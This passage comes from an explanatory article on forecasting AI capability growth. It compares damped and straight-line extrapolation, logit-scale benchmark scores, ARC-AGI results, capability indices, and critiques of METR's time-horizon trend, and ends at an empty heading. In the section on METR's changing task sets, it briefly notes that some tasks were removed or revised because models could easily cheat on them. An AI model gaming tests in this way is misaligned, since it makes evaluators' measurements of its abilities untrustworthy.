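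The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. After 2030, it holds growth at the 2029–2030 rate.

| Milestone | Delay compared with extrapolating the trend |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

The delays are long because a milestone due shortly after the bend falls in the slow period. Suppose growth on a log scale drops to a quarter of its old rate. A milestone that the old trend would have reached one year after the bend now takes four years, a delay of three, and one that was two years away takes eight, a delay of six. Milestones due before the bend are not delayed. AI models reach a given task length at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so the 80% milestone is delayed more. The forecast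 is a straight line with a bend, and unlike a damped trend it has no ceiling.

Later data have not tested the spending path, because the projected slowdown was still about two years away in late 2026. But the data do cast doubt on the link between compute and capability. Globaia, a group that visualizes scientific data, summarizes METR estimates from October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that about 80% of the speedup came from AI helping researchers.

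If AI can do much of the research work, the variant that includes researchers becomes more relevant. It assumes that a company's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If AI assistance made the effective research workforce grow fivefold a year instead, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only about a third, and the delays would be shorter. But when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data, the delay to one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

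## How should a trend in benchmark scores be extended?

Unlike training compute, a benchmark score has a fixed maximum of 100%. As a score nears that limit, its gains must shrink, however fast the models are improving. A damped trend can fit this flattening closely, but the flattening isn't evidence that capability is leveling off, because it happens when few unsolved questions remain on the test.

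### The logit scale

A common remedy is to extend the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage. If *p* is the score as a fraction, the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 12% has a logit of about −2, and 88% has a logit of about 2. The logit has no upper or lower limit, and any forecast *x* on this scale converts back to a score between 0% and 100% through *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

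Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 5% to 12% in a year. The logit rises from −2.94 to −1.99, a gain of 0.95. Adding the same gain in each of the next two years gives logits of −1.04 and −0.09, or scores of 26% and 48%. With φ = 0.8, the next two gains are 0.76 and 0.61, and the forecasts are 23% and 35%.

| Forecast from scores of 5% and 12% | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Limit |
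|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, percentage scale | 19% | 26% | 47% | none (passes 100% in year 13) |
| Damped, percentage scale, φ = 0.8 | 18% | 22% | 31% | 40% |
| Straight line, logit scale | 26% | 48% | 94% | 100% |
| Damped, logit scale, φ = 0.8 | 23% | 35% | 64% | 86% |

Switching from percentages to logits raises the two-year straight-line forecast by 22 points. Damping the logit forecast lowers it by 13 points, which still leaves it above the undamped forecast made in percentages. The choice of scale may therefore matter more than the choice of φ.

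If the logit keeps rising by 0.95 a year, the scores are 5%, 12%, 26%, 48%, 70%, 86%, 94% and 98%. The yearly gain grows from 7 points to 22, then shrinks to less than 4. Someone who saw only half of this series might conclude that progress was accelerating, if it was the first half, or slowing to a stop, if it was the second.

The logit scale has its own problems near the ends. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has an infinite logit. Going from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 50% to 91%, although the first gain takes only nine more correct answers on a test of 1,000 questions.

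The true limits may also differ from 0% and 100%. Random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. A forecaster who knows both limits can correct for this by measuring the score as a share of the distance between them. On the four-option test, a score of 40% is then 20% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

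### Should the gains shrink on the logit scale too?

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, forecast the size of improvements to benchmark records, measured on the logit scale. They collected 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. In their model, each new record on a benchmark tends to bring a smaller gain than the last. The model's forecasts were more accurate than predicting no improvement.

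The paper considers two ways the gains might shrink. If each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before, scores follow a damped trend in which each step is a new record instead of a year. If the gains follow a power law, they shrink quickly at first and then more and more slowly. None of the paper's benchmarks had more than 13 improvements, too few to tell which version was right.

Much longer histories were available for speedrunning, in which people compete to finish video games as fast as possible. A power law fitted the 1,731 records across 25 categories well, with an average exponent of about −1.3. At that exponent, the tenth improvement is about 5% as large as the first, measured on a log scale.

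Progress per year doesn't have to slow when gains shrink from one record to the next. If the average gain halves but records come twice as often, the yearly gain stays the same. A forecaster who estimates the damping parameter φ per record therefore can't convert it to damping per year without also predicting how often new records will be set.

Erdil and Sevilla concluded in 2023 that machine-learning benchmarks were far from saturated and that sudden large improvements were unlikely, though possible. Several benchmarks have since saturated very quickly.

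### Two benchmarks that filled up

The researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests for AI systems. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that the system has not seen before. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, places the system in small interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal.

The ARC Prize organization tests AI companies' models and runs competitions for programs that work offline. The first score in the table comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025), the launch scores from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), and the September results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz reported the November results, and the competition results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

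| Test and setup | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, company models | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, offline competition | 2025 | winning entry | 24.03% |
| | December 2026 | Fields Model | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, at launch | March 2026 | leading models | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
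| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose by 67 points in a year. Another 67-point gain would take it to an impossible 158%. Repeating the year's gain on the logit scale would take it to 99.7%, which is at least possible. But the score can't rise by more than 8.75 points however much AI improves, so the benchmark can measure little further progress.

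The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the setup. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. These changes raised GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 points, about five times the 7.6-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup. Even within the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 38.6% and 62.7% as ARC Prize raised its reasoning effort from medium to maximum.

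A forecaster who drew a trend line from September's 62.7% to November's 100% would therefore mostly be measuring the change in setup. Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so even published figures may need checking before anyone fits a trend to them.

The standard scores allow a rough test of extrapolation, if the launch scores came from a comparable setup. The scores rose from 1% in March to 62.7% in early September. Two more months at the same rate would give about 85% on the percentage scale and 92% on the logit scale. The better of the two November scores was 79%, so damping would have helped on either scale.

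This is a single two-month forecast, and its starting score is known only to be below 1%. If the leading models had scored 0.1% in March, the logit forecast would be 96%.

Models can keep improving after their scores reach the maximum. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and a later model could use even fewer or cost less to run.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

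Forecasters can avoid the ceiling by moving to harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones, if they can place all the benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who had answered different test questions. It estimates the test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks. Their model is

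score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the capability of an AI model, *D* is the difficulty of a benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a logit back into a score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score changes as capability rises, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions.

The calculation starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. Software then adjusts all the numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Only differences between *C* and *D* affect the predictions, so Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero point and a unit. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1.

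In the following example, two benchmarks have difficulties of 1 and 2 and slopes of 4.

| Capability of the AI model | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 98% |

The three models are equally far apart in ability, but progress seems to stop after the second model on the easier benchmark and to have only begun on the harder one. The second model got useful scores on both benchmarks, so its results link them.

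Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted numbers explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

### Forecasts from the index

The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. Ho and colleagues extended this linear trend by three years, to about 4.4 in October 2028.

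To give this number a meaning, they compared the index with the time horizons that Kwa and colleagues had measured. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and the fitted relationship was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

An extra 0.1 units of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 1.45, so small changes in the index forecast can change the implied time horizon a lot. Starting from GPT-5's score and adding 0.55 a year gives 4.3 after three years, while damping with a yearly φ of 0.9 gives 4.0. The damped forecast is only 0.3 lower, but it implies a time horizon about a third as long.

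An undamped trend with a slope at the bottom of the interval, 0.45 a year, also reaches 4.0. So over three years, moderate damping changes the forecast about as much as ordinary uncertainty in the slope does.

Ho and colleagues checked what their method would have forecast in September 2024. Its straight-line forecast was slightly too low over the following year, and damping would have made the error larger. They chose that date as a hard case because it came just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier afterwards was a reasoning model.

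Data from three families of Llama models give an estimate of how much of the trend depends on compute. Capability rose by about 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. With compute held fixed, better algorithms added about 0.3 units a year (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5).

A forecaster can use these figures to estimate how much to damp the index for a known cause, such as slower growth in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, it contributes about 0.27 units a year, and algorithmic progress brings the total to 0.57. If compute growth drops to 2.5-fold and the algorithmic contribution stays the same, compute contributes 0.15 and the total falls to 0.45, a reduction of about 20%. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the same drop would slow the growth of log time horizon by 43%, because algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute.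 Forecasters who agree about future compute may therefore still disagree about how much to damp their capability forecasts.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the approach to continuously updated data on a rescaled index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 in October 2026. By November 11, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this score was above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. A damped version of that trend would have underestimated the score by more.

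The index has an arbitrary zero point, like the Celsius scale, so differences between scores can be compared but ratios can't, and the rise from 166 to 174 does not mean that Fable 5.2 is 5% more capable. The differences are also uncertain. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian version of the index that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

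A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken. The index therefore depends on which benchmarks people happened to run, and the collection probably favors mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

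The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate, because few models do well on them. When almost every score is near 0%, a hard benchmark looks the same as an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

### Is the straight line real?

Ho and colleagues fitted the index without using release dates or training compute, so they did not directly build in a straight line, and capability could have curved upward or downward over time. But whether the trend looks straight depends partly on the S-shaped curve they chose to link capability to scores.

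Suppose three successive models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. Squaring the numbers gives 1, 4 and 9, which looks like acceleration. Taking square roots gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, which looks like damping. All three scales rank the models in the same order, and they predict the same scores if the curve that converts capability into a score changes to match. Benchmark scores alone therefore can't establish that any one of these scales is the true one.

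For example, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year on the index is the same as multiplying the time horizon by about 7.6 every year. Critics who call AI progress linear and enthusiasts who call it exponential could therefore both be describing this trend.

Damping the index is like damping the time horizon on a log scale, and applying the same φ to the horizon in minutes would give a much lower forecast. Forecasters can reduce the confusion by converting their forecasts into something others can check, such as a score on a named benchmark under a stated setup.

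### Time horizons have a scale problem too

Time horizons have no ceiling and are measured in familiar units. But METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. More precisely, it assumes that the logit of an AI system's chance of success falls linearly with the logarithm of human time.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve shared by all the AI systems. In a second model, they also estimated each task's difficulty from the systems' successes and failures. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, but rose roughly in a straight line outside that range.

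They tested the curves by repeatedly hiding about a fifth of the 79 groups of related tasks and predicting the results on them. Both of their models beat METR's approach on all 12 measures, but most of the gains were for systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same results.

A flat stretch like this can make steady progress look like a spurt followed by a slowdown. Suppose a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans normally adds 1 unit of difficulty, but going from 2 to 30 minutes adds only 0.2. If ability rises by 0.6 units a year, a system with a one-minute time horizon reaches 38 minutes after one year, 2.5 hours after two and 10 hours after three. Growth drops from 38-fold to fourfold a year, and a forecaster using a damped trend would treat the drop as a sign that growth was fading.

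In METR's data, the effect on the overall trend was small. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability without converting them into human time, the points almost coincided with METR's published trend after rescaling. METR's trend may therefore be a good measure of ability on these tasks, even where the label in minutes is misleading. But the tasks take humans at most about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in the same way for longer tasks. Time horizons would shoot up if difficulty levelled off again as tasks got longer, and stall if it rose steeply.

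The choice of success rate adds another complication. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% time horizon as

*h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 10 hours, the 80% time horizon is 2.5 hours when β = 1 but only 38 minutes when β = 0.5. Until March 2026, METR also fitted these numbers with an unintended penalty term, and removing it lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

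Even with the scale settled, a good fit to past results isn't enough to identify the right curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's data. The curves matched past results about equally well, but their forecasts diverged sharply.

### How far can errors in human time move the trend?

METR defines a task's length as the average time humans took when they completed it successfully. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results.

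| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in human times | intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | 28% to 47% longer |
| Shift all times by the typical difference between people | up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because multiplying every human time by the same factor moves the line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope. The level still affects forecast dates. If time horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error in the level shifts the forecast date of any milestone by about five months.

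These variations don't address Nguyen and Fithian's objection that equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for AI. ErnestScribbler refined how METR measures human time, but a doubling time can be stable even if the doublings are easy for AI in one period and hard in another.

The slope could also be wrong if the errors in human time grow with task length. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and time horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. If the recorded times were correct for one-minute tasks but only half the typical programmer's time for 16-hour tasks, the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the rest.

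## Is the growth in AI time horizons slowing down?

METR's estimates show no clear slowdown so far. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Time horizons grow 3.3-fold a year at the first rate and tenfold at the second. Under a damped trend, each doubling would have taken longer than the one before. But METR changed its tasks twice between these estimates, and most of the speedup seems to date from around 2024, so we can infer little from them about what happened during 2026.

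### METR's changing estimates

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 of its 33 models again. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

| Tasks | Trend since | Doubling time, days | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
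|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 2019 | 196 | 162 to 223 | 3.6-fold |
| | 2023 | 165 | 129 to 211 | 4.6-fold |
| | 2024 | 109 | not published | 10-fold |
| January 2026 set | 2019 | 197 | not published | 3.6-fold |
| | 2023 | 131 | 107 to 161 | 6.9-fold |
| | 2024 | 89 | not published | 17-fold |

The speedup also appears on the original tasks alone, where the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 as the starting year moves from 2019 to 2024. The new tasks made the speedup look larger. They lowered the estimate for the first GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320, which shortens the doubling time between those two models from 5.6 months to 5.0. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time measured from 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates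 for the earliest models.

Fits to short periods are also unstable. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, METR's fit to both years together gave 109 days on the original tasks, shorter than either estimate, because a few strong new models had been added at the end of the series.

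November's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between January's estimates for the trends since 2023 and since 2024. The growth rate METR reported at the end of 2026 was therefore not unusual for the previous two years. Growth in time horizons sped up around 2024, and the estimates since then are too uncertain to show whether it has sped up further or slowed slightly.

METR had to change its tasks again because too few were still hard for the best models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its dashboard in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model solves nearly every task, researchers can't tell from the results whether its time horizon is 20 hours or 200. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and used estimates for the rest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's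 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the November set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours.

### The case for a plateau

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data were at least as consistent with a plateau as with continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models, released between GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

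*h* = γ × σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the release date, and γ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set the curve's steepness and the date of its inflection point, after which the yearly gain in hours shrinks. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues included newer models and found an inflection point that had already passed, on June 6, 2025.

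METR objects to sigmoid fits in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential. If growth hasn't started to slow, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimated ceilings. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the models of 2025 already showed a slowdown.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a plateau. They split capability into the base model and reasoning, which developers began to train for explicitly with OpenAI's o1. The two multiply:

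*h* = γ₁ × *b* × (1 + γ₂*r*)

The base factor *b* and the reasoning factor *r* both follow sigmoids over time, and *r* is zero for models that don't reason. On this account, base models improved exponentially until scaling them up became too expensive, and growth then came from reasoning instead. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for *b* and June 2026 for *r*.

A product of sigmoids that level off one after another can keep growing until the last one passes its inflection point, because the percentage growth rates of the factors add up. Well before its inflection point, a sigmoid grows at a constant percentage rate. At the inflection point that rate has halved, and long afterwards the sigmoid hardly grows at all. If three equally fast factors together double capability every 7 months, doubling takes 10.5 months once the first has leveled off and 21 months once the second has.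 After the third levels off, growth nearly stops.

A fixed set of factors therefore leads to a kind of damping, but the growth rate falls in steps instead of by a constant proportion. Growth can continue at the old rate only if new factors keep appearing, as reasoning did. Ge and colleagues leave it to AI experts to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

They say that they are not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. *Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has a firmer title, which states that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially", but it repeats the disclaimer. It also calls for stricter methods of evaluating AI forecasts.

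### Does the sigmoid fit better?

The single sigmoid fits far better than METR's exponential by average squared error. The square root of that error is the size of a typical miss, which must be in minutes, judging by the size of the numbers.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
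| Base × reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues measured all these errors in sample, on the same 15 models they had used to fit each curve. The single sigmoid has three adjustable parameters and METR's exponential has two, which gives the sigmoid an advantage on past data that may not carry over to new models.

The sum of squared errors in minutes also depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about a thousand times as much to the total as a 20% error on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, where the two errors count equally, while Ge and colleagues fitted the single sigmoid to the minutes themselves. Scoring both curves by squared error in minutes therefore favors the sigmoid, which was chosen to minimize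 that error.

The bottom row shows how much the fitting method matters. The version with two exponentials can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if its reasoning term is set close to zero, yet its error is more than eight times as large. This is because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the record of which tasks each model solved, while the errors in the table are for time horizons. They acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in such different ways is unfair.

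In a rough reconstruction from METR's published estimates, a single sigmoid that has its inflection point in June 2025 and passes close to the models of late 2024 and 2025 puts GPT-4's time horizon at well under a minute. METR's estimate was more than five minutes. The error is small in minutes, but on a log scale it is larger than any error that METR's exponential makes on the recent models.

### Later models and the ceiling

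A sigmoid of this type is symmetric, so it reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which here falls in June 2025. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. These estimates put the curve at a little under two hours in June, so it would level off at roughly three and a half hours.

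METR had already published an estimate above that ceiling. In December 2025 it put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last model in the fit, at 4.8 hours on the original tasks. The interval, from 1.8 to 21 hours, was too wide for this estimate alone to rule out the plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is almost eight times the ceiling, though on different tasks.

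The version that multiplies a base factor by a reasoning factor allows more growth. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. Extending METR's original trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes, released in February 2025) gives a little over five hours for July 2026. If the base factor had nearly leveled off by then, the product could only about double again, to around ten hours, because the reasoning factor would be roughly halfway to its ceiling. Opus 4.6's central estimate was already higher than that in February 2026, although its interval included ten hours.

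Time horizons did not level off at either predicted height. The original exponential, METR's seven-month trend, was also too low by 2026. Ge and colleagues' more general warning has held up better. A close fit to past time horizons was weak evidence about the next year, as it was for the four curves that Moss compared.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) describes a test of each curve on results that were not used to fit it. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest models, forecast all the later ones, then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process. This expanding-window validation is a form of rolling-origin evaluation, and it mimics forecasting in real time. They chose a lead time of six months for the main comparison.

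The test covered four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a log scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from a coding test called WeirdML V2. There were eight candidate curves:

| Type of curve | Number | Can growth slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 1 | no |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | 1 | yes, between the two groups |
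| A line with at most one break, if the data justify it | 1 | yes, at the break |
| Smooth curves, from slight acceleration to a "singularity" | 5 | no |

The data supported acceleration on the first three measures, and the separate lines gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the old trend implied and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

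A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 results best. Recent training has not concentrated on that benchmark's setting, in which models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

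The test provides no evidence against damping, because Epoch AI did not include a damped curve. It allowed the five smooth curves to bend upward but not downward, so a gradual slowdown could have shown up only as a good score for one of the straight-line fits, such as a line whose slope drops at a breakpoint. Damped trends have the opposite restriction. A φ of at most 1 lets growth weaken but never strengthen, so a fair test would have to include curves that can bend upward and curves that can bend downward.

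The separate lines also do not imply that growth will keep accelerating. Each line on the log scale represents exponential growth at a constant rate, and the speedup happens once, when the leading models switch from one line to the other. Epoch AI's description agrees up to that point with that of Ge and colleagues, who also divide progress into a base phase and a reasoning phase. They differ on how the reasoning phase continues. Data from before April 2026 could hardly have settled this, because the product of sigmoids and METR's exponential still gave similar forecasts.

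The separate lines also benefited from hindsight. No reasoning models had been released by early 2024, so a forecaster at that time could not have fitted a line to them. The forecaster would have had to predict that a new kind of model was coming, how much it would initially raise time horizons, and how fast they would grow afterwards.

### Twelve months from November 2025

The table shows how damping would have changed a forecast made in November 2025, when the best measured time horizon was about 5 hours. It extends that horizon at METR's original doubling time of 7 months and at a faster one of 4 months, close to the trend since 2023. It then damps the faster trend on a log scale in two ways.

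| Forecast from 5 hours in November 2025 | After 12 months | After 24 months | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours | none |
| Doubling every 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours | none |
| 4 months, damped, φ = 0.9 applied monthly | 15 hours | 21 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 months, damped, φ = 0.9 applied yearly | 36 hours | 209 hours | 1.7 billion hours |

With a monthly φ of 0.9, the damped trend grows over the next twelve months by as much as 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹², or about 6.5, months of growth at the current rate. That is 1.6 doublings, or a factor of 3.1. After a year, the damped forecast is almost the same as undamped growth at the slower rate, so one observation would not be enough to tell them apart. After two years, they differ by a factor of about 2.6.

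Taken at face value, METR's 27-hour estimate is higher than a forecast with a monthly φ of 0.9 would ever reach, and lower than every forecast that stays close to a 4-month doubling time. A monthly φ of about 0.97 would have matched it, and so would undamped doubling every 4.9 months.

The starting value alone is too uncertain to conclude that growth slowed from a doubling every 4 months to one every 4.9. On the January task set, METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Reaching 27 hours a year later required a doubling every 3.7 months from the bottom of that interval, but only every 10.4 months from the top. The 27-hour figure is also uncertain, which would widen this range further.

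The changed tasks add another problem. If time horizons really double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so 27 hours in November 2026 implies 2.7 hours in November 2025, only about half of the 5 hours in the example. Perhaps the new tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same length, which would lower every estimate, or perhaps Opus 4.5 was ahead of the trend when it came out. In either case, a trend line shouldn't combine an old starting value with a new end value. Nguyen and Fithian also found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI, so the doubling time would probably vary somewhat even if the underlying ability improved steadily.

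### AI that speeds up AI research

Every source of damping discussed so far involves using up money, electricity, or the room for improvement in a technique. But better models could accelerate the trend, because they can help researchers build the next ones.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR its forecasts and data on training methods, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI assistance, and found no bottleneck that would prevent a further speedup.

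Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. It described the redactions as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine them. The redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a forecaster deciding whether to damp the trend would most want to see.

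The estimated speedup also depends on where the analyst places the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two of Anthropic's estimates from April 2026, which use a version of the capability index that includes internal benchmarks.

| Break in the trend at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9-fold |
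| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3-fold |

The larger figure depends heavily on one model. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above Opus 4.6 after two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. If that gain was an isolated jump, extending the steep line beyond it would greatly exaggerate future growth.

Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because including them raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. The choice of models may also explain why METR's time horizons show no similar change during 2026, since the November update covers only public models from several companies, while the assessment includes one company's internal models.

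A permanent increase in the growth rate is different from growth that keeps accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question into three links: better models must provide more research labor, that labor must increase total research effort even if computing power does not grow faster, and the extra effort must produce still better models. He finds the first link much stronger than he had thought. He is less sure about the second, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas.

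The arithmetic of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research resembles damping. Suppose AI assistance raises research speed by 10%, and the better models that result raise it by another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The boosts add up to 20%, and the growth rate settles at a new, higher level. Each boost is half the previous one, like a φ of 0.5. If each boost were larger than the last, the loop would behave like a φ above 1, which Gardner and McKenzie considered too dangerous for automatic forecasting.

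Davidson thinks the twofold speedup rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, on which extra labor is almost useless unless computing power grows equally fast. A bottleneck could still appear later. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, in which case research would have to wait for bigger training runs. He concludes that the evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration is real but not overwhelming, and that it "could go either way". If growth in training compute slows after 2028, as OpenAI's spending plans implied, that slowdown and the research speedup will push the trend in opposite directions.

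### Work that is hard to check

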